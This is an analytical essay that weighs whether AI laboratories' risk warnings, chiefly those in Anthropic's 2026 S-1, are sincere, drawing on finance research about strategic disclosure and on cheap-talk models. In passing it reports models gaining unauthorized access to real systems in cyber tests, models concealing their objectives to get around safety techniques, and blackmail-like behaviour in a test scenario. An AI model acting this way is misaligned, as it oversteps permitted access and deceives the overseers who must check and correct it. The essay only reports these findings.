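Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft of its S-1, and it made the filing public on October 26. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages. The corresponding section for SpaceX, a rocket company that also develops AI, was 38 pages out of more than 250. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives the section's length as 69,800 words for Anthropic, 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta.

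The length of a risk section is a poor measure of how worried a company is. Meta, then called Facebook, went public in 2012, and risk sections have been growing for years. Quantinuum's has almost three quarters as many words as Anthropic's, though few people see its business as a threat to civilization. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, who noted that long lists are common.

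The passage about extinction was more unusual. Mills considers Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the passage in full. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", and by regulators and others, that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers do not use appropriate safeguards.

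Read literally, this statement is about other people's concerns, so an executive who thought those concerns were nonsense could truthfully sign it. It contains no name, date or figure, so it would score zero on Hope, Hu and Lu's measure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes the company for mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and argues that it is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". The wording also hides who is concerned. Dario Amodei, who has to sign the S-1 as chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

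Anthropic would have found it hard to leave extinction out of its risk factors, because its employees had discussed the danger so publicly that an investor suing over the omission could have quoted them. In September, after Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's 10% estimate, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would handle the subject and included joke risk factors. Since journalists could predict the warning six weeks before it appeared, its inclusion told outsiders very little.

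Other passages are more informative because another company could not copy them. Mills reports that, according to the filing, four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. Outsiders can't easily check that reassurance, but the account is detailed enough for them to ask which systems were involved, when it happened and what Anthropic did next.

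This passage would score low on the measure of specificity, because a bare count such as "four models" is not a name, date, percentage or sum of money. A better test is whether a sentence would become false if a rival copied it into its own prospectus. The passage on unauthorized access would, and so would parts of the discussion of politics. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, describes a warning that the company's position on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Nolan connects the political risks to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which designated the company a national security risk after it refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models.

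The passage on concealment is less detailed but still useful, because it describes a trend that Anthropic has observed. Nolan reports that Anthropic said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behavior. It warned that its ability to measure whether they are aligned, meaning whether they act as people intend, "may decline as a result". This weakens any reassurance based on the company's own tests, and a company that presents itself as the careful laboratory would presumably prefer not to say so. But Anthropic gave no rate of concealment in the passage, so a reader can't tell whether it is common or rare.

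Anthropic's admission about its safeguards is similar. It wrote, in effect, that they "have been and may in the future again be" circumvented, without specifying whether by people or models. After the Alphabet and Facebook cases, any careful lawyer who knew of a past failure would have insisted on the words "have been", so the words show that Anthropic knew of failures but not that it was unusually candid.

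Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". Any large AI laboratory could have written this. The warning contains no estimate of the loss and no example of an insurer refusing coverage. But outsiders can check it without relying on Anthropic by asking insurers how much AI liability they are willing to cover.

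Because Item 105 concerns harm to investors, Anthropic presented catastrophe, job losses and rogue AI as possible harms to itself, as Chakravorti (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. He wants a second document on the harm to everyone else. He also found a warning that the company's public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Candor therefore carries a legal risk, since a company that describes a danger also creates evidence that it knew about it.

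### Comparing the prospectus with voluntary warnings

If Anthropic's voluntary warnings are sincere, they should roughly match what it wrote when investors could sue over its words.

| Subject | In the prospectus | When no law required it |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Some people are concerned that advanced AI without safeguards could threaten humanity | Amodei put the chance at between 10% and 25% |
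| AI acting on its own | It could "take harmful actions independently and at scale", with no date given | In September, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months AI might lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet |
| Blackmail | AI models, including Anthropic's, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail | In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs of one fictional scenario |
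| Weapons | Its most capable models have shown abilities that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons | In September, it disclosed that it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons |

The prospectus matches Anthropic's other public statements well on what models have already done. Anthropic had reported the blackmail result 17 months before it published the prospectus, and in more detail. On the future, the prospectus is vaguer and milder than Amodei, who wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay for the general public, that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and doubted that society was mature enough to use it.

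Anthropic's leaders may retreat from their boldest predictions when they have to sign them, but fear of lawsuits doesn't easily explain such a retreat. Shareholders who lose money rarely complain that a company made its dangers sound too serious, so liability should have pushed Anthropic toward stronger warnings. A numerical estimate does carry some legal risk, because under the Omnicare ruling an opinion can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about its basis. Amodei's range is also his personal estimate, which his colleagues may not share.

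Anthropic may have expected a chance of extinction as high as 25% to put investors off. If its leaders had thought the figure would raise the share price, the prospectus would have been an obvious place to print it. The mild wording is evidence against the theory that they use extinction warnings to attract investors. The evidence is modest because investors had already heard Amodei's estimate, so Anthropic could benefit from it without repeating it in a document that exposed the company to lawsuits.

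Anthropic's earlier drafts could provide better evidence. A company that submits a draft S-1 confidentially must make it public at least 15 days before executives begin formally pitching the shares to investors, so researchers can compare the June draft with the October filing. If the June draft already contained the passage on extinction, the publicity over Coxon's September resignation can't explain why Anthropic included it. If the passage first appeared in October, the lawyers may have added it because leaving it out had become too risky.

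## When bad news benefits the company that releases it

Investors tend to believe bad news because they assume that no company would damage itself with a false warning. Rogers and Stocken found no evidence that gloomy forecasts were less biased than cheerful ones, yet investors at first took the gloomy ones at face value. Share prices corrected for the bias later. Companies in industries with few competitors forecast more pessimistically than others when outsiders would have struggled to detect a distortion. They may have hoped to discourage new competitors from entering a profitable market.

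Bad news can also help managers who are about to receive stock options, or a company that is about to buy back shares, negotiate wages or ask the government for protection from imports. Researchers can often work out when these events will happen and which kind of news would help, so they can check whether companies change what they say around those times.

### Stock options and the price on the grant date

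A stock option gives an executive the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, called the exercise price. Companies usually set it equal to the share price on the day they grant the option, so the executive gains if the price is low that day.

Suppose a chief executive receives 65,000 options to buy her company's shares at $50, the market price on the grant date. If she exercises them when the shares reach $70, she makes $20 on each, or $1.3 million. If a gloomy announcement had pushed the price down to $47 just before the grant, she would make $23 on each at the same $70, an extra $195,000 in total. On the grant date the dip is worth less than that, because the shares may never rise above the exercise price. David Aboody and Ron Kasznik calculated that each dollar off the exercise price adds about 68 cents to the value of an option, according to Buell (1999). For an average grant of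 65,000 options, that is about $44,200 per dollar.

Aboody and Kasznik (2000) studied 2,039 option awards to chief executives between 1992 and 1996, at 572 companies that made their awards on nearly the same date every year. Buell reports that companies were more likely to disclose bad news before the award and tended to hold good news until afterwards.

Share prices support the claim about good news better than the claim about bad news. Lie (2004), in *On the timing of CEO stock option awards*, notes that abnormal returns were almost 2% in the 30 days after these awards, but statistically indistinguishable from zero before them. The direct evidence about forecasts is also thin. Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues (2018), in *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months*, note that Aboody and Kasznik examined only 70 earnings forecasts. Managers who received options just before an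 earnings report were more likely to issue pessimistic forecasts than those who received them afterwards, when investors had already seen the results.

### Moving the news or moving the grant

Aboody and Kasznik chose companies that grant stock options on fixed schedules because, if a company can choose the grant date, a low share price on that date may simply mean that it moved the grant rather than timed its announcements.

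In *Good Timing*, Yermack (1997) studied 620 stock option awards to chief executives of large American companies between 1992 and 1994. The companies' shares beat the market by more than 2% over the 50 trading days after an award. Yermack concluded that chief executives received options shortly before good news, and he rejected the idea that companies had manipulated the dates of the news.

Lie proposed that some companies chose the grant date afterwards, by looking back for a day when the price had been low. In the 30 trading days before 1,668 unscheduled awards, the average abnormal return was minus 3%. In the 30 days after, it was almost 4%. For scheduled awards, the fall and the rise were each only about 1%. Lie also found that the part of returns explained by the wider market tended to be low before unscheduled awards and high afterwards. Executives may know what their own company will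 announce next week, but they can hardly know what the whole market will do, so this pattern fits better with companies picking the date in hindsight.

Lie's inference about backdating was right. Andrews (2018), in *How CEOs Reinvented the Dating Game Scandal in Stock Options*, reports that prosecutors charged more than a hundred executives and convicted 12 after the practice became public in 2006.

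Even a little freedom over the date can spoil the test. Lie counted an award as scheduled if it came within a week of the previous year's date, and these awards still showed traces of the market-wide pattern. The traces disappeared when he kept only awards made within a day of the anniversary.

Many companies responded to the scandal by fixing their grant dates in advance. This prevented backdating, but executives then knew exactly when a low share price would benefit them. Robert Daines, Grant McQueen and Robert Schonlau studied the effect in *Right on Schedule* (2018). Andrews reports that across 1,500 companies, shares did 1.9% worse than those of comparable companies in the 90 days before a grant, and 1.1% better in the 90 days after. At companies that were hard to value, where announcements could strongly influence investors, the figures were 3.5% and 3.4%.

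Daines argues that the recovery is suspicious because shares should continue to do poorly if the bad news is genuine. Investors sometimes overreact to genuine bad news, but that wouldn't explain why they overreact just before executives receive options. The dip also had causes other than warnings, as the researchers found evidence that companies shifted profits between quarters and raised research spending before a grant.

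*CEOs profit from issuing negative news releases ahead of stock option grant* (Roddel, 2019) reports that Tim Hubbard and three colleagues collected companies' news releases from 2009 to 2013 and found more negative ones before option grants, especially where the chief executive earned less than others in similar jobs. University of South Carolina's *CEO Stock Option Timing and the Positivity of Information Releases* (2019) describes the finding more mildly, as less positive language in press releases during the six weeks before a grant, which is very different from inventing a danger.

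Most of these executives may have believed everything they announced. An executive who learns in April that she has lost a big customer, and announces it before her May option grant instead of after, is giving a sincere warning at a convenient time. The option studies rarely show that executives would have announced bad news they didn't believe. But they do show that executives can profit from announcing bad news, so the fact that an announcement is unfavorable is a poor reason on its own to believe it.

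### Buybacks, wages and tariffs

When a company buys back its own shares at a low price, the shareholders who keep theirs gain at the expense of those who sell, and managers usually keep theirs. Brockman, Khurana and Martin (2008), in *Voluntary disclosures around share repurchases*, found that companies released more bad news, and worse news, in the month before a buyback. Their earnings forecasts in that month were too pessimistic. The tendency was stronger when managers owned more of the company.

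*Do managers provide misleading earnings guidance before stock repurchases?* (2017) disputes this conclusion. It compared 3,181 companies that bought back shares to competitors of similar size. The two groups' forecasts were about equally pessimistic relative to analysts' expectations, and about equally close to the profits later reported. But after the forecasts, the share prices of the companies buying back shares did about 1.5 percentage points worse. Brockman and colleagues had judged how bad a forecast was by how the share price responded, so they couldn't tell whether managers misled investors before a buyback, or whether investors overreacted to an honest forecast and managers took the opportunity to buy cheaply.

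According to the later study, managers also probably gain too little from buybacks to have reason to mislead investors. If a misleading forecast lowered the share price by 5%, a manager with $10 million in shares would gain at most $17,000 from the buyback. The same fall would reduce a typical chief executive's pay that year by about $43,000. The two studies cover mostly different years, so managers may have behaved worse in the 1990s. Still, buybacks provide weaker evidence than option grants that managers issue pessimistic forecasts to benefit themselves.

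A company negotiating wages has a reason to look poor. *Do Managers Withhold Good News from Labor Unions?* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2013) examined South Korean companies between 2003 and 2007. Most Korean companies negotiate with their unions from April to June. Companies with strong unions published less good news in those months, then released it gradually afterward. Bad news showed no such seasonal pattern, so the study is evidence that companies withhold good news during negotiations, not that they issue more warnings.

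The Korean companies with stronger unions disclosed less in words, but their sales and profit forecasts were about as accurate as other companies'. Chung and colleagues suggest that managers avoid distorting figures because a union can later compare them with the results. Like verbal disclosures, a warning about the distant future is hard to check, so a company has similar freedom to shade it.

Manufacturers that want tariffs on imports have to convince officials that foreign competition is hurting them. Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, found that American companies used accounting entries called accruals to report lower profits than expected in the year the government completed its investigation. An accrual records income or a cost before any cash changes hands. For example, a steelmaker might raise its estimate of the bills its customers will never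 pay from $2 million to $7 million. This would reduce its reported profit by $5 million without changing how much cash it has.

David Godsell, Michael Welker and Ning Zhang found a similar pattern in the European Union. In QSB Insight's *Telling a Tale for a Tariff*, Welker explains that officials compare an industry's profits during the alleged injury with its profits in earlier years. The companies' unexplained profits were too high by about 1% of assets in the earlier years and too low by about 1% in the years of alleged injury. At a company with $500 million in assets, the two differences together would add about $10 million to the apparent damage. *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe* (Godsell, Welker and Zhang, 2017) reports that companies understated their profits less if they were also raising money from investors.

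Both tariff studies are about accounting choices, not warnings. They show that companies will make themselves look worse when officials reward it, but a manager willing to adjust an estimate of unpaid bills might still refuse to warn of a danger she thought was imaginary.

### Share sales and quiet periods

A company selling shares wants a high price, so researchers studying share sales usually look for excessive optimism. Lang and Lundholm (2000), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings*, found that publicly traded companies selling additional shares began disclosing much more six months before the sale. The increase was greatest in the kinds of disclosure the companies had most freedom over, and tended to be largest when existing shareholders were also selling. It remained after the researchers accounted for the companies' current and future profits.

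Share prices rose before the share sale both at companies that had sharply increased their disclosure and at companies that had kept it steady. When the companies announced the sale, shares in the steady companies fell only slightly and then performed normally. Shares in the companies that had increased their disclosure fell much more and continued to do badly afterwards. Lang and Lundholm suggest that the extra disclosure was hype, which investors partly discounted once they learned that the company had shares to sell.

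*Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry* (Shroff, Sun and colleagues, 2013) describes this as a study of only 41 small industrial companies in 1992. The companies that suddenly began disclosing more may also have differed in other ways. For example, a company with a new product has more to disclose and may need money to build a factory for it.

American law limits what a company can say before a share sale, during what is known as the quiet period. The Securities Act of 1933 forbids a company to offer shares before it files a registration document, and the SEC interprets "offer" to include publicity that might arouse public interest in the company. The company's intentions don't matter, so even a sincere warning about a product could cause legal trouble if it attracted investors. The rules were also vague about when the quiet period began. Before 2005, companies responded by publishing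 less than usual in the 90 days before filing. Lang and Lundholm found no increase in forecasts before share sales, but this is little evidence of honesty because the rules specifically discouraged forecasts.

The SEC relaxed the rules in 2005. A company can now speak freely until 30 days before it files, provided it doesn't mention the sale, and large, established companies can speak at any time. Companies can also keep publishing the kind of factual information they regularly release. For a company selling shares to the public for the first time, this protection covers routine information meant for people such as customers, but not forecasts.

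Shroff and colleagues tested whether companies used their new freedom to hype their shares. Companies issued about 36% more forecasts and 17% more press releases before share sales than they had under the old rules, which brought both back to normal levels. The additional news was disproportionately good, but the shares did not later fall as they should have if it had been exaggerated. The researchers caution that their sample was too small for a strong test. They also cite evidence that companies had hyped their shares until Congress tightened corporate reporting rules in 2002, which may explain why Lang and Lundholm found signs of hype and Shroff and colleagues did not.

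Silence during a quiet period is hard to interpret. If an AI laboratory stops warning about its models a month before filing for a share sale, its executives may have stopped worrying, or their lawyers may have told them to stop talking. More warnings during that month would be better evidence of sincerity, because the lawyers would probably have advised against them.

### Testing warnings against incentives

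The first step in testing a company's warnings is to write down what kind of news would benefit the company at that time, before looking at what it said. Otherwise, a critic can find a selfish motive either way. The critic can accuse a laboratory of advertising the power of its technology if it issues a frightening warning before a share sale, or of hiding risks from investors if it says nothing.

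Predictions are most convincing when the news changes direction along with the incentive. *Voluntary disclosures and the exercise of CEO stock options* compared chief executives who exercised their options and immediately sold the shares with those who kept them. Executives who planned to sell wanted a high share price, while those who planned to keep the shares had reason to want a low one on the day of exercise. American tax is generally due on the gap between that day's share price and the exercise price. Companies published more good news before executives exercised and sold, and more bad news before they exercised and kept the shares. Welker describes a similar reversal in tariff cases. When officials reviewed existing tariffs to see whether they were helping, companies that had once understated their profits began to overstate them.

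Critics should also list in advance the periods in which they would consider a warning suspicious. Suppose a laboratory has eight product launches, funding rounds and government hearings in a year, and a critic suspects any warning released up to two weeks before or after one of them. If these periods don't overlap, they cover 32 of the year's 52 weeks, so a warning released on a random date would have a 62% chance of looking suspicious.

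The best periods to study are those whose dates the company can't adjust to suit its news. If a chief executive sells shares in a month full of good news, she may have arranged the news to help the sale, or taken advantage of a good month. Edmans and colleagues avoided this problem by predicting sales from the months in which executives first became free to sell shares and options they had received several years earlier. In those months, companies released 20% more news whose timing they could choose. The increase was in good news only, and companies released less news in the months just before and after. News that they couldn't easily time, such as earnings reports, did not increase.

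The date of a laboratory's first share sale is less useful because the company chooses it, and an impressive new model could prompt both the sale and a sincere warning.

After writing down the prediction, an analyst needs to compare the company's warnings in the window with its earlier warnings, with those of similar companies outside the window, and with what the company says after the window closes. The invented example below counts warnings per month around one laboratory's share sale.

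| | Before the window | During the window | After the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory selling shares | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Similar laboratories not selling shares | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The laboratory issued three more warnings a month during the window than before it. Similar laboratories issued one more, perhaps because new research had worried everyone, but that shared cause does not explain the other two. Afterwards, the laboratory issued two fewer a month than the others. It may have brought forward later warnings, much as the chief executives moved good news into the months when they could sell. If it had continued to issue five a month, a discovery of its own would be a better explanation.

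There are too few AI laboratories for this comparison to be as reliable as one based on thousands of companies. The other laboratories may also be preparing share sales, or may issue warnings in response to the first laboratory's. Counting warnings treats a remark in an interview as equal to a detailed test report, so researchers should also compare how severe each warning is and how confident the company sounds.

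### Why steady warnings are better evidence

When a company gives much the same warning whether or not it benefits, that pattern is better evidence of sincerity than a warning on any single date. Suppose a company that believes in a danger warns about it in 80% of periods, regardless of the incentive, while a company that doesn't believe in it warns in 90% of periods when warning helps it but only 20% of periods when warning hurts it, such as during a lawsuit over the same danger.

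If a company issues a warning when alarm helps it, the likelihood ratio is 80/90, or 0.89, which lowers an even chance of sincerity to 47%. If it issues one when alarm hurts it, the ratio is 80/20, or 4, which raises an even chance to 80%. If the company warns in both situations and makes each choice independently, the ratios multiply to about 3.6 and the chance is 78%, with nearly all of the evidence coming from the warning issued when alarm hurts the company.

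Repeating a warning is therefore evidence of sincerity only if the company's incentives have changed in the meantime. A promoter would also give the same warning in two periods that both reward alarm, so the chance that a company doing this is sincere falls to 44%. For an AI laboratory, it therefore matters whether investors, customers and officials want different things. If danger impresses all of them, the laboratory never has to show that it would give the same warning when alarm hurts it.

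A company's warnings can also stay the same out of habit, as when it copies last year's risk factors into this year's report. A company that believes its warnings should change them when its evidence changes. It should sound more worried after a bad test result, even during a difficult lawsuit, and less worried after a reassuring result, even if it is about to sell shares to investors who find the danger exciting.

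## Warnings that also advertise: one message, several audiences

When an AI laboratory publishes a warning, investors, customers, rivals and officials all read the same words, and the laboratory may want each group to react differently. Critics have mostly focused on one group at a time. Some argue that frightening warnings impress investors and customers, and others that they persuade governments to pass rules that hurt the laboratory's competitors.

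### Danger as an advertisement

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to selected organizations because it was so good at finding software flaws. Two weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected in an interview for Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*. He called the announcement "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to threatening people with a bomb and then offering them a shelter for $100 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus describes a "scare, hype, release" routine that began in 2019, when OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. Amodei and others who wrote that announcement later moved to Anthropic.

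For these warnings to be promotional, people must take danger as a sign of capability. Investors or customers must also value the capability more than they fear the danger. Finally, the company must have been willing to give the warning for that benefit without believing it.

People probably take some dangers as signs of capability. A model that finds serious flaws in widely used software can presumably do other difficult programming. But a report that a chatbot gives bad medical advice does not make the chatbot look capable, so the charge that warnings also advertise applies to only some of the dangers that laboratories describe.

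Whether fear attracts money is less clear. Marcus points out that Anthropic's valuation leapt after the Mythos announcement, but its revenue was also growing very fast. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) cites a report that annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August, more than seven times the pace at the end of 2025. Investors would pay more for almost any company growing that quickly. Anthropic's shares did not yet trade publicly, so researchers can't measure an abnormal return around the announcement. Customers may also have reacted badly, as the title of *Anthropic's Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy* (Olson, 2026) suggests.

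Marcus's main evidence that Anthropic would have warned anyway is that it released a version of Mythos two months later. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* also mentions the quick release and sympathizes with the cynics. But Marcus acknowledges that Anthropic added guardrails first, and a company that believed its warning might also hold a model back, add safeguards and then sell it.

Altman's comparison also has a factual problem. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic gave the organizations $100 million in credits to use Mythos and donated another $4 million to open-source security. So the shelter in Altman's comparison was free at first, although free credits can win customers who pay later. Altman runs a competing company and has a reason to belittle the announcement, but he could still be right.

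Marcus has also accused both companies of "pre-IPO marketing", meaning publicity ahead of their first share sales. According to Daily Sabah, he was talking about their proposals for a possible slowdown in AI development, which he thought were meant to address a public backlash. This differs from the theory about frightening investors into buying. A company trying to calm the public should emphasize its safeguards, while one trying to excite investors should emphasize what its model can do.

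### Alarm as a way to burden rivals

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature" (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*).

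Yann LeCun, a French AI researcher then at Meta, made a similar accusation after Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with little human oversight. He said companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to get rules that shut out open-source competitors, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

This charge first assumes that warnings lead to stricter rules. Warnings can at least prompt demands for such rules, as when Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation after the cyberattack report. But companies may also disclose risks to avoid regulation. In *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019) modelled companies threatened with stricter disclosure rules and found that they mostly volunteer just enough information to prevent those rules. A laboratory's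 safety report could therefore be meant either to invite regulation or to prevent it.

The charge also depends on the rules hurting rivals more than the company that warned. If a rule cost every AI developer $20 million a year, a company with $65 billion in revenue would spend 0.03% of it to comply, while a startup with $100 million would spend 20%. But if the rule exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the startup would pay nothing and the large companies would bear the cost.

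Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei answered in more detail in August 2026. Kahn quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down the leading AI companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors". Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models.

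These exemptions are good evidence against the claim that Anthropic wants to crush startups, but weaker evidence about its aims toward larger competitors and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed-model laboratories stand to benefit from more scrutiny of open ones. Amodei argues that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because their developers can't withdraw access or update the safeguards. This technical difference is real, but a rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model would effectively ban his open competitors. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models, so whether LeCun is right about the effect depends on the text of each proposal.

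Even if a rule did help Anthropic, the benefit wouldn't show why the company had warned. Kahn accepts that large restaurant chains may find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but argues that the public is still better off with the rules. His defense of regulation doesn't settle the question of motive either, because a company could support a good rule for selfish reasons.

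Some critics complain that warnings are bad for business. The investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for encouraging the public's negative view of AI, which has contributed to opposition to data centers. Amodei replied, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that the main cause was a long-standing distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry. He would rather critics attacked AI companies for failing to deliver promised benefits than argued about "messaging and marketing". His reply doesn't address whether the warnings attract investors. Altman and Baker could both be right, because the same warning may excite investors and turn a town against a data center.

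### How one audience can keep a company honest with another

In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) study a speaker who addresses two audiences that will react differently. The speaker knows which of two situations is true, the audiences don't, and nobody can check the claim. They show that both audiences may believe a public statement even though neither would believe it if told privately.

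Suppose a laboratory has either a powerful model or an ordinary one and can announce that its model is dangerous. If investors believe the announcement, they provide more money, especially if the model is powerful and later performs well. If officials believe it, they impose costly rules.

| | Powerful model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from investors who believe the warning | 10 | 3 |
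| Cost of rules from officials who believe it | 6 | 6 |
| Net result of warning | +4 | −3 |

In private, the laboratory would tell investors that its model is dangerous and officials that it is ordinary, whatever the truth, so neither audience would learn anything. Both audiences hear a public warning, and the laboratory gains from it only if the model is powerful, so both can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. One of their examples is a company that wants bond raters to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor.

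The result depends on how much the rules cost. If they cost only 2, a laboratory with an ordinary model would also gain by warning, and the warning would stop being informative. If they cost 12, even a laboratory with a powerful model would stay quiet.

A second audience can also make a speaker less honest. Farrell and Gibbons mention letters of recommendation, whose writers may be less frank if the candidate will read them. In a laboratory experiment, Battaglini and Makarov (2014, *Cheap talk with multiple audiences*) found clear evidence that adding an audience changes how people communicate. Participants also conveyed more information in games where honest communication was theoretically possible.

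Gigler (1994), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures*, applied the idea to a company that is raising money while facing a competitor. The company wants investors to think demand for its product is high, so it can sell a smaller share of itself for the same amount. But it wants the competitor to think demand is low, so the competitor will produce less. Raghunandan (2015), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures (Gigler '94)*, explains that investors and the competitor would both ignore a private message, but can believe a public one if it is vague. For example, the company might credibly announce that demand is in the upper half of the possible range, without giving an exact figure. This works only if the company needs a moderate amount of money. If it needs a great deal, it cares too much about impressing investors, and if it needs very little, it cares only about misleading its competitor.

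A competitor can therefore make a company's claims more believable. *Disclosure-Disciplining Mechanisms* similarly finds that disclosures can become more credible when they reveal more to competitors. It also finds that the threat of shareholder lawsuits adds credibility only in certain circumstances.

Competitors have a different effect when a company can stay silent but can't lie. *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) restates a model that Alfred Wagenhofer published in 1990, in which a rival attacks a company if it believes the company is valuable enough. Suppose companies are equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100, a rival attacks any company it believes is worth at least 70, and an attack costs the company 50. One possible outcome is that companies worth less than 30 or between 70 and 80 stay silent.

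Investors then pay 30 for a silent company, the average value of the two groups. A company worth 75 would be left with only 25 if it disclosed its value and the rival attacked, which is less than 30, so it stays silent. A company worth 90 would still have 40 after an attack, so it discloses. In another possible outcome, every company discloses. By this reasoning, a silent AI laboratory may have nothing impressive to report, or it may have a model just good enough to provoke its rivals.

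### Who would punish an AI laboratory for exaggerating?

Nobody can check an executive's estimate of the chance of human extinction, so Farrell and Gibbons's theory applies to it more directly than Wagenhofer's. The estimate is credible only if some audience would penalize the company for exaggerating, and investors who admire powerful technology would not.

If Sacks is right that officials respond to alarm by burdening Anthropic's rivals, both investors and officials would reward exaggeration. If Amodei is right that the rules he supports slow down the leading companies, greater alarm could hurt Anthropic, and its warnings deserve more trust. Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic proposed pausing the development of the most advanced AI only if no competitor took advantage, a condition widely seen as nearly impossible to meet soon. Anthropic gives up little by offering a pause on those terms.

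Exaggeration might also hurt a company with the public, if Baker is right that frightened people oppose data centers, and with rivals, who may work faster if they think the company is ahead. But a company can avoid these consequences by telling each audience something different in private. If it told investors that its model was unmatched and officials that the model was nothing special, neither group would have much reason to believe the company.

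### Ding's model of warnings and rivals

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models warnings that outsiders can check. A laboratory tests its model and privately learns whether it has a dangerous capability. The laboratory also knows whether it has reached a technical milestone that gives it a lead its rival can still close. If the test finds a danger, the laboratory can publish the evidence or say nothing, but it can't warn without evidence.

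A warning lets defenders act, for example by fixing vulnerable software. A rival laboratory also sees the warning and decides whether to speed up its own research. The confirmed danger makes rushing riskier, but the rival may suspect that a laboratory with a dangerous model is ahead, which makes catching up more valuable. If the rival speeds up, a laboratory that is ahead loses more than one that is not, because it has a lead to protect.

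Suppose 60% of laboratories with dangerous findings are ahead. The rival gains from accelerating only if there is more than a 40% chance that the laboratory is ahead, as would be the case if accelerating cost 4 and catching up were worth 10 when the laboratory is ahead and nothing otherwise. The rival's acceleration costs the laboratory 2 if it is ahead and 1 if it isn't. Publishing the evidence costs the laboratory between 0 and 5, with every amount equally likely, and brings it a benefit, *b*, which includes the lower risk of an accident that would hurt the laboratory and any outside reward, such as a subsidy or publicity.

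Start with a benefit of 1.2. If the rival never accelerated, laboratories that were ahead would warn as often as the others. They would then give 60% of the warnings, so the rival ought to accelerate. If it always accelerated, laboratories that were ahead would lose 2 to gain 1.2, so none of them would warn, and accelerating would be pointless. The rival therefore accelerates after only some warnings, just often enough that 40% of them come from laboratories that are ahead. In Ding's notation, the probabilities of 60% and 40% are *q* and *u*, and the losses of 2 and 1 are *K*_H and *K*_L. The share of warnings after which the rival accelerates is *b* divided by

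*K*_H + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K*_H − *K*_L) ÷ (*q* − *u*) = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1) ÷ 0.2 = 2.8.

With a benefit of 1.2, the rival accelerates after about 43% of warnings (1.2/2.8). A laboratory that is ahead then warns only if publishing costs less than about 0.34 (1.2 − 2 × 0.43). For other laboratories, the limit is about 0.77. If publishing costs 0.5, a laboratory with the same evidence of danger will warn if it is behind but not if it is ahead.

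Now suppose a subsidy raises the benefit to 2.0. The table shows what happens among 1,000 laboratories with dangerous findings, 600 of which are ahead.

| | Benefit of 1.2 | Benefit of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories that are ahead and warn | 41 | 69 |
| Other laboratories that warn | 62 | 103 |
| Chance that a laboratory that warns is ahead | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that the rival accelerates after a warning | 43% | 71% |
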